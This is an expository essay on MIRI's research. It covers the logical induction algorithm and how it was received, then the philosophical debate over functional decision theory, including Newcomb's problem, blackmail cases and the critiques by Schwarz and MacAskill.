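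## Logical induction and its reception

MIRI released the result it considered its most impressive in September 2016, and that year's external reviewers never saw it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and revises those probabilities as it computes. By the end of 2017, a prominent machine-learning researcher had reviewed the work enthusiastically, and it had helped MIRI win a grant more than seven times the size of the previous one.

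### Probabilities as prices

Some beliefs ought to change just because someone has thought for longer. Andrew Critch gave three examples in slides for a talk also called *Logical Induction*. The probability that a ten-sided die lands on 7 is 10%, however long anyone thinks about it. Given a snapshot of the die, the probability might rise from 10% to 15% and then 16% as someone works out what the picture implies. The probability that the tenth digit of √10 is 7 also starts at 10%, but drops to 1% and then 0 as the calculation proceeds. Probability theory has rules for responding to new observations, but the changes in the last two cases involve no new observations. Critch, one of the paper's five authors, wanted rules for these cases too, and a theory that would explain why 10% is a better first guess about the digit than 50%.

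Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the share on day n, where a "day" is a round of computation. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.5, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ that day for 50 cents each. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements, Dₙ. For example, Dₙ might contain everything provable from the axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters. The aim is to set sensible prices for statements long before the prover proves or disproves them.

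"Logical Induction" adapts an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that if someone's probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can sell them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. No real reasoner can avoid every Dutch book, because a bookmaker only has to know one theorem that the reasoner does not. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can win without limit while risking a limited amount.

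### When a trader exploits the market

The theory replaces bookmakers with traders, which are programs that each produce a list of buy and sell orders every day. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Its orders can depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices. For instance, a trader may gradually increase its purchases of a share as the price falls from 9 cents to 8, but it may not switch abruptly from selling to buying at 8.5 cents.

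Many of the trader's shares will be in statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, so their value depends on whether those statements turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore considered every plausible world. A world labels each statement true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it labels everything in Dₙ true and respects the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still be mathematically impossible if the prover has not yet ruled it out.

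If Tᵢ stands for the trades on day i, including the cash paid or received, then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the trader's net worth on day n in world W. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world W plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's possible debt is limited but its possible gains are not.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the statement on day 100, the trader has spent about $50 by then, and would lose all of it in a world where the statement is false. From that day on, no such world is plausible, so every share is worth $1, and after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed about $50 while its gains keep growing.

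A trader can also profit from statements that the prover never settles. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the prover has proved "φ or ψ", in every plausible world at least one of them is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion.

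### A worked example with the digits of pi

A suitable example needs digits that no trader can work out in time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose positions in the decimal expansion of pi using the fast-growing Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out. Let φₙ be the statement that the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7. φₙ is quick to write down, but computing the digit takes an enormous number of steps.

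Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no efficient rule can pick out a subset in which 7s are more or less common. Garrabrant and colleagues' term for such a sequence is pseudorandom. A trader can then profit from any price other than 10 cents:

| Price of φₙ | What the trader does | Average profit per share | Profit on 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | Sells | 40 cents | $400 |
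| 20 cents | Sells | 10 cents | $100 |
| 12 cents | Sells | 2 cents | $20 |
| 10 cents | Nothing | – | – |
| 5 cents | Buys | 5 cents | $50 |

The trader might, for instance, collect 50 cents for each share it sells and pay out an average of 10 cents, because one share in ten pays $1.

The trader must also limit its risk. If it bought a share every day at 5 cents, it would accumulate unsettled shares, and in some plausible world all of them would be worthless. Its possible losses would then be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the market. To avoid this, it waits for the prover to work out the digit for one share before it buys another. To satisfy the continuity rule, it might buy nothing at 9 cents, half a share at 8.5 cents and a whole share at 8 cents or less.

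If the price were 8 cents or less on infinitely many days, this trader would make money without limit, which the criterion forbids. A similar trader would do the same if the price were 12 cents or more on infinitely many days. The same argument works for any margin of error, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach 10 cents as n increases. When the prover eventually computes a digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $1 or $0.

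The algorithm does not need to start with the information that pi has ten possible digits or that they look random. The result does assume that the digits are unpredictable, which Garrabrant and colleagues did not prove. The trader could also wait long enough only in theory, because no physical computer could work out the digit at even the fourth position. The proof requires only that every digit is worked out eventually.

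### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm has to defeat infinitely many traders, so it begins by listing them. Every efficiently computable trader consists of a program and a polynomial limit on its running time, and a computer can list all such pairs. If a program exceeds its limit on some day, it makes no trade that day.

Next the algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its orders so that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It then combines copies of every trader, one for each whole-dollar budget, into a single "trading firm". Trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), which limits the firm's total possible loss to $2. But if any single trader could exploit the market, so could the firm, because the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits.

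The remaining task is to find prices at which the firm cannot make money. Each price can be adjusted by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at that price, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. This adjustment varies continuously with the prices because the firm's orders do. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm does not trade, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and it cannot profit from either.

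The price moves towards the view of whichever trader has been right. Suppose the firm contains just two traders. At a price of p dollars, the first would buy 3 × (0.1 − p) shares in φₙ and the second would buy 0.5 − p, with negative numbers meaning sales. The first trader has three times the weight of the second, and their orders cancel out at 20 cents. If the first keeps winning until it has 99 times the weight, they cancel out at 10.4 cents.

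A computer cannot always find the fixed point exactly, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm could gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These gains total less than $1 over all days, so the firm cannot exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader can either.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that they or earlier researchers had wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it also has ten others. They thought this was good evidence for the logical induction criterion, since the usual argument for standard probability theory is also that many desirable properties follow from avoiding Dutch books.

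The proofs mostly follow the pattern of the pi example, describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. The final prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem ends up at $1. A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between $0 and $1. If its price fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, halving the price each time. It would spend less than $1 in total and could own an unlimited number of shares.

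The more striking results concern prices before proofs are found. If a program can list a sequence of theorems quickly, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof takes much longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Similarly, if exactly one of several statements is always true, their prices come to add up to about $1 before anyone knows which one is true.

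These results combined the goals of the two earlier papers that the external reviewers had criticised. A logical inductor automatically satisfies the standard of *Inductive Coherence*. It also handles the growing batches in *Asymptotic Convergence*, giving each result a probability of about one half if nothing can predict the next batch.

Because the algorithm is a program, it can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. One example is "the price of this statement on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and should be priced at $1; otherwise it is false and should be priced at $0. With continuous trading, the price approaches 50 cents. MIRI explained that it oscillates very slightly around that value, so that no efficient method can predict which side it will be on.

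Löb's theorem limits how far a system that relies on proof can trust its own future reasoning, but a logical inductor can have a limited form of this trust by using probabilities. Roughly, given that it will later assign φ a probability above p, it now assigns φ a probability of at least about p. This cannot hold exactly for every statement, because φ might be "I will later give this statement a probability below p", which is false if the later probability is above p. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the present reasoner only approximate access to its future probabilities. The result is directly relevant to how an agent could trust a cleverer successor.

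### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches by brute force, and they did not work out its running time, which depends heavily on the order in which it lists traders and fractions. Users also cannot direct it at a particular question, so someone who wanted to know about Goldbach's conjecture would have to let it work on everything at once.

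Logical induction's guarantees also don't apply to any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, it could give every statement a probability of zero on day 23. This is far from the finite-time guarantees that machine-learning theorists expect.

A faster algorithm would not fully solve this problem. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε. Someone could then find out whether any given statement is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price was too low for a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of any unprovable statement settles below $1. But no algorithm can decide which statements are theorems of a theory strong enough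 to describe computer programs, so no such program can exist for any logical inductor.

One of the 2016 reviewers had suspected much the same about *Inductive Coherence*, and the suspicion was essentially right for logical inductors. The proof rules out only a single rule that covers all theorems. Useful rates may still exist for narrower classes of statements, but Garrabrant and colleagues did not provide any.

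### MIRI's case for an impractical algorithm

MIRI answered with the same comparison to Solomonoff's ideal predictor that Soares used to defend *Inductive Coherence*. Garrabrant and colleagues noted that the predictor's basic approach, which is to consult many hypotheses, reward accuracy and penalise complexity, is now common in statistics and machine learning. Ensemble methods, for example, combine many predictors and often outperform the best single one. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would inspire similar methods for reasoning about mathematics and programs.

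They also identified a difference between logical inductors and ordinary ensembles that such methods might use. Each member of an ordinary ensemble makes its own predictions, whereas each trader in a logical inductor sees the combined prediction and only has to find a mistake in it. If a share of φ costs 30 cents and a share of "not φ" costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both and make 30 cents without knowing what φ means, because one of them will pay $1. A large collection of simple traders, each checking for one kind of inconsistency, could therefore produce beliefs that satisfy many constraints at once.

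MIRI's announcement gave an example of how the theory might help with alignment. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what people want by watching them, and sees someone make a losing move at chess. If it models the player as a perfect reasoner, it will conclude that the player wanted to lose. It would do better to model the player as someone who wants to win but has not worked out all the consequences of the move. Logical induction is a mathematical model of such a reasoner.

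The comparison with Solomonoff's theory fairly describes what kind of theory logical induction is, but it is a weaker basis for predicting that logical induction will lead to practical algorithms. MIRI's announcement went further than the paper and credited Solomonoff's theory with giving rise to ensemble methods, but two of the best-known ones have other origins. Boosting came from a question in computational learning theory about whether weak predictors could be combined into a strong one, and bagging came from a statistical technique for resampling data. So the history does not show that an uncomputable ideal tends to produce practical algorithms, even if people can later describe those algorithms as approximations to it.

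Machine-learning researchers sometimes value existence proofs. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units. Textbooks still teach the theorem, although it does not explain how to find the right network. People were already training neural networks when it was proved, and it reassured them that the networks were not fundamentally limited, but there was no such existing practice for logical induction to support.

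By the field's usual standards, then, logical induction shows what is possible but is not yet a contribution to method. The result was still valuable, because Hutter and colleagues' earlier proposal had attractive properties that no algorithm could approximate, and it was not obvious that a computable one could have so many of the others. To find out whether the idea had practical value, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested picking a narrow domain, using only very fast traders, and finding approximate prices by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. They called the outcome "an empirical question" that remained to be tested. A successful experiment of this kind would have impressed machine-learning researchers far more than another theorem.

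### Publication and the response from mathematicians

The full paper runs to more than 120 pages, far more than a machine-learning conference could expect its reviewers to check. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared at TARK, a conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge that brings together computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers. The short version states the main results, sketches a few arguments and refers readers to the full paper for the proofs. TARK was a sensible venue for the subject, and acceptance there is some evidence that specialists found the work worthwhile, but it is little evidence of what machine-learning researchers thought, since most of them do not follow the conference.

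"Logical Induction" thanks the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the machine-learning researcher Jan Leike and Paul Christiano for comments and discussions. Aaronson's work also influenced the theory, because he had argued that any account of logical uncertainty must take computational complexity seriously. Neither the acknowledgments nor Aaronson's influence on the theory should be read as an endorsement of the paper.

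Mathematicians discussed the paper in public within days. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduced the work to readers of The n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. Yuan was excited by the work and hoped mathematicians would pay more attention to it. He speculated that it might clarify the informal probabilistic arguments they use for and against difficult conjectures.

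The philosopher David Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was less satisfied. He was interested in how mathematicians form reasonable hunches, and he thought analogy explained much of this. Leonhard Euler, for instance, found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating (sin x)/x as if it were an ordinary polynomial, long before anyone had a theorem to justify this. Corfield expected little help from a theory that offered no way to focus on a particular conjecture.

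Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor would detect any analogy that an efficient program could detect. For example, if two quickly generated sequences of statements were usually true or false together, the inductor's probabilities for one would come to reflect its probabilities for the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies could be expressed as matching sequences of statements. Yuan thought that Corfield was asking how people reason, whereas the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should reason. Benson-Tilsen's and Yuan's replies are reasonable, but neither explains where good hunches come from. The algorithm finds its "ideas" by running through every possible efficient program.

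Two better-known mathematicians also commented but did not assess the paper. Terence Tao pointed to a proposal by the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak for treating such uncertainty within complexity theory, and added that the proposal did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended looking at economists' models of bounded rationality, which account for the effort that thinking takes. Soares, another of the paper's authors, answered that he hoped logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. The exchange was friendlier than most of the 2016 reviews, and the participants took the problem seriously. But these were blog comments, and at least one commenter said he had not read how the algorithm worked.

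### The anonymous review and the 2017 grant

The strongest praise from within machine learning came in a private review. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. It said it had acted sooner than expected largely for two reasons, one of which was a "very positive" review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding both in the field and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

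The other reason was that a large grant to MIRI would now stand out less. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had worried that such a grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach, but it had since made several more grants in AI safety.

The new grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected in 2016. After weighing its technical advisers' opinions and arguments, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. It added that it would not normally make such a grant to any lab because of one review, and that it also valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective and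 history in the field.

A funder willing to take risks can reasonably treat one expert's enthusiasm as a sign that a project is worth funding, even if most experts expect it to fail. That enthusiasm is weaker evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general thought. Open Philanthropy did not explain what the reviewer had admired or how many other people it had asked, and someone already interested in AI safety was more likely than most to be sympathetic. The review is still evidence that at least one highly regarded machine-learning researcher could see merit in MIRI's mathematics. It also suggests that the 2016 review would have gone better for MIRI if logical induction had been ready in time.

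### Who took the work further

Some younger machine-learning researchers also took an interest. In February 2018, Garriga Alonso (2018) presented the work in a talk titled *Logical Induction*, scheduled for an hour and a half. It took place at the University of Cambridge, in a seminar room of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, a well-known machine-learning group in the engineering department. The slides were hosted on a website about value alignment, so the talk was probably aimed at people who already cared about the subject.

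The most direct continuation of logical induction has been theoretical. Garrabrant and colleagues had admitted that a logical inductor forms beliefs but does not make decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related account of an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. Each efficiently computable hypothesis pairs a recommended choice with a promised reward. The agent has to keep testing every hypothesis and follow those whose recommendations yield the promised reward. Demski had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, but Conitzer is a computer science professor with a long record in mainstream AI research. Their paper also appeared at TARK.

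Christiano, who had privately assessed logical induction in 2016, later founded the Alignment Research Center, which has taken a different approach to a similar problem. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a general way to estimate mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Mathematicians often assume, for instance, that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise their estimate. A logical inductor would instead learn which patterns to trust from its record on earlier questions. The centre hopes to use arguments short of proof to explain the behaviour of neural networks, so its work has a clearer link to machine learning than logical induction had.

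Both projects show that capable researchers still consider the underlying problem important. But they are theoretical, and neither carries out the experiment with fast traders that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed.

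## MIRI's decision theory among philosophers and machine-learning researchers

Philosophers have argued about the problems behind MIRI's decision theory since 1969, so, unlike logical induction, it had outside experts ready to judge it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The two philosophers who criticised this rule in most detail thought it was wrong, although a leading philosophy journal later published a defence of it. Machine-learning researchers have since taken up some of the same problems, mostly without using the theory.

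### Three ways to choose

Under all three competing theories, an agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in what the agent should imagine when she considers an action.

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the action as a piece of news, and asks what outcome to expect on learning that she has taken it. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) asks what the action would bring about, and holds fixed everything it cannot physically affect. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced this choice. If V is the value of the outcome, they choose the action a that maximises:

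- EDT: E[V | Act = a]
- CDT: E[V | do(Act = a)]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and means setting one variable to a chosen value and then changing only what depends on it. The causal agent sets her physical act, while the functional agent sets the output of the procedure she is running, given her probabilities P, her map G of what depends on what, and her observations x.

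The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In the table, p is the causal agent's own estimate of the chance that the closed box is full.

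| Theory | Value of the closed box alone | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | Closed box |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | Closed box |

The evidential agent reasons that people who take one box nearly always find it full. If she takes both, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which averages $11,000. The causal agent reasons that the money is already in the box or not, so taking both gains her $1,000 however likely the box is to be full. The predictor foresees this argument, so causal agents usually leave with $1,000. The functional agent gets the same figures as the evidential agent, but for a different reason. The predictor had to work out what her decision procedure would do, so when she imagines the procedure choosing differently, she imagines the prediction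 changing too.

FDT and EDT give different recommendations when an action is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) illustrates this with a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter arrives. If she pays, she can be confident that she has no termites, so an agent following EDT pays.

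But paying does not affect whether a house has termites. If 1% of houses have them, homeowners lose an average of $10,000 to termites whether or not they would pay, and those who would pay lose another $990 on average to the letter-writer. Agents that follow causal or functional decision theory refuse to pay, because the presence of termites does not depend on their acts or their decision procedures.

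Philosophers found FDT's verdicts hardest to accept where they differ from those of both causal and evidential decision theory. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once the demand arrives, causal and evidential agents pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The functional agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded. Above an error rate of 0.1%, the functional agent pays too.

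### Why MIRI thought AI systems would face these problems

Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to meet such situations often, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Two copies of a bargaining program that negotiate with each other face a twin prisoner's dilemma. A system faces something like Newcomb's problem when its programmers decide how to treat it by predicting what it will do. Anyone who has a language model's weights and the random seed it uses can, in principle, reproduce its output exactly, which no one can do with a person. *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI's later survey of agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the difficulty as having "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world".

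Causal decision theory is also unstable. A causal agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow would commit today to taking only one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. A causal AI system that could rewrite itself would therefore abandon the theory for future problems of this kind, so its designers could not count on it to keep the rule they had given it.

### The rejected paper and the published one

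Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal, which rejected it after at least one round of revisions. Wolfgang Schwarz, a referee who works on decision theory, reproduced parts of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended letting them revise the paper again. He thought it made a significant point, but found it unclear and inaccurate in places, and too quick to dismiss the rival theories. He also said it ignored close relatives of FDT, including Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" theory and a proposal by David Gauthier. He denied that the journal had rejected the paper because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals reject over 95% of submissions.

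The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected in the field, published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2020. Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and the paper engages much more closely with leading versions of causal theory. It also admits a large gap, leaving for later work an account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different and of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as one. So philosophers were willing to publish work on FDT when it met their usual standards. Publication does not mean that they agreed with it, and Schwarz remarked that he is rarely convinced by the arguments in papers he reads.

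The other long critique came from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who said he was not much of a decision theorist. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) wanted to understand why people in the community around LessWrong took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and he ended up agreeing with the academics.

### The bomb and the blackmail letter

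MacAskill's main example has two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation showed her taking Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from her choice.

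Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a functional agent takes Left and burns, because if her procedure chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the bomb out. He thought any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who knows for certain the outcome of each option should choose the one with the best outcome.

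Abram Demski of MIRI defended taking Left in a comment under the essay. He judged an agent by how well her policy does on average, using the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone makes a prediction. By that measure, always taking Right costs about $100, while always taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of a horrible death. Left is better unless dying that way is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. This is the standard of updateless decision theory, a theory related to FDT that Wei Dai proposed earlier, in 2009. Another commenter pointed out that the example doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, then a real agent who sees a bomb can take Right without changing the prediction, and the updateless answer is also Right. The disagreement remains only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

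Schwarz raised much the same objection to functional decision theory's advice to refuse a blackmailer who asks for $1 to keep a ruinous secret. He thought it "insane" to refuse, since the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, but conceded that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises. When a reader replied that functional agents rarely receive such demands, he agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. He still preferred to compare agents facing the same problem, however they got there. On that comparison, causal agents do better because they pay the dollar and keep their secret.

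Schwarz also had an example that depends less on this choice. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has the child and is miserable, while a causal agent in his position has none and is happy. The same reader answered that FDT makes such a man more likely to exist, but that helps only if his existence is still at stake when he decides, and Schwarz denies that it is.

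### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defended FDT mainly by claiming that it matches or beats its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides. They admitted that they could not define fairness exactly. In one example they gave, someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, yet an FDT agent is always punished.

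MacAskill thought the comparison begged the question, because each theory has its own account of expected utility and does best by that account. He also distinguished which act is right from what sort of agent to be. A causal theorist can apply causal theory to both, and conclude that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is right even though it is better to be a cooperative person. Schwarz suggested changing what agents want. A causal agent who cares about her twin will cooperate, and one with enough pride will defy a blackmailer. Such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thought that situation practically never arises in a world like ours.

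This last assumption is much safer for people than for software. If copying and accurate prediction become routine, designers will need to know how their systems behave in these situations, whichever act philosophers call rational. MacAskill accepted that what to program into an AI is a real question, but he expected the answer to be messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the agent's surroundings and computing power. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a July 2026 post, describes the debate as stuck, with both sides holding to their intuitions.

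### Which computations count as the same

FDT also needs to identify which things in the world depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill doubted that this question has a definite answer. He imagined a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two machines compute the same thing if the foreign sign means "positive", but different things if it means "negative". Their internal workings don't determine which reading is right, so whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm may depend on how someone chooses to read the predictor's symbols.

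Many predictors would not run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, a predictor could beat chance by asking where the agent was from. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, although the situation looks much the same to the agent as it would if the predictor ran her algorithm. One could also imagine a series of cases in which a simple physical cause gradually becomes more like a thinking predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny change would have to reverse FDT's advice.

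Demski suggested that functional theorists could accept taking both boxes when the predictor uses nationality. MacAskill replied that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski answered the calculator objection by saying that other theories have similar trouble once the agent is a program that can prove things about its own actions. That is especially true of EDT, but a causal agent can decide to take both boxes without knowing what algorithm anyone is running. The objection matters least for exact copies of a program on identical machines, and a great deal for two different models with similar training. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 question about an opponent who matches the agent's choice 98% of the time still has no agreed answer.

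### Supposing that mathematics were different

A deterministic procedure can give only one output for a given input. If an FDT agent's procedure chooses one box, asking what would happen if it chose two is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares said FDT's main drawback was the lack of a good theory of such suppositions.

Schwarz explained why the problem is serious. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive an absurdity. But everything follows from a contradiction, so by this method, supposing that FDT recommended taking both boxes would imply both that the closed box was empty and that it contained a million dollars. Probabilities have the same problem, because a coherent agent who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of what follows from them, including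 that the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether a procedure that gave a different answer to this problem would still give the same answer to others.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued in their 2017 paper that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. They reasoned that mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though denying it may be a contradiction, and that an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions about her predictors. In their worked examples, they assumed that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on her procedure. They called finding such a map perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

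The comparison with mathematicians does not fully hold, because someone who wonders about an unproved conjecture does not know whether it is true, whereas a functional agent may be almost certain that she will take one box and must still imagine her procedure doing otherwise. Logical induction does not solve this problem, since it explains how to be uncertain about mathematics but not how to suppose that a known fact is false. Schwarz proposed a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option", which could be true. Demski pointed out that updateless theory also avoids impossible suppositions when a single agent faces a fully specified set of possible moves and outcomes. The bomb problem meets those conditions, but problems with several agents or uncertainty about mathematics do not, and they were a large part of why MIRI wanted the theory.

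### Dewey's comparison with philosophers

Daniel Dewey viewed this work much more favourably than the rest of HRAD. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, but far fewer professional philosophers supported it than he would have expected. He put this down to social dynamics and poor communication, which raises the question of why he did not excuse HRAD's lack of support among AI researchers in the same way.

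He considered the comparison and thought it plausible in advance, but he lacked independent evidence that the HRAD work was good. For decision theory, he relied mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who he knew had evaluated it seriously, and partly on not having seen good objections. He gave little weight to his own assessment. The AI researchers who had looked closely at HRAD, by contrast, were mostly unimpressed. In both fields, then, he trusted the people who had studied the work over the many who had ignored it.

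That rule is reasonable, but it makes Dewey's conclusion depend on a handful of people, and later evidence has weakened the contrast on both sides. He wrote in 2017, before Schwarz and MacAskill had published their objections. Both had studied the theory and made good arguments about algorithms and impossible suppositions, so substantive disagreement probably explains more of the philosophers' cool response than Dewey thought. Poor communication explains some of it too, since Schwarz found the paper unclear. The machine-learning researcher who praised logical induction in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant decision gave HRAD something like the expert support Dewey had found missing, though this was only one person praising one result.

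### Newcomb's problem in reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers came to these problems by asking what their own algorithms would do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a NeurIPS 2021 paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, begins with driverless cars. If a car drives carefully on random days, other drivers don't know which days those are and treat it normally, so careful driving looks like a good idea. Once a whole fleet is known for caution, people cut in front of it. The result of driving carefully depends on the car's policy, its general pattern of behaviour, as well as what it does at that moment.

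In the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues also let them depend on the agent's policy, and called the result a Newcomblike decision process. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the agent takes one box. For any given q, taking one box earns 10q on average and taking both earns 10q + 5. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5q, so an agent earns 10 by always taking one box and 5 by always taking both.

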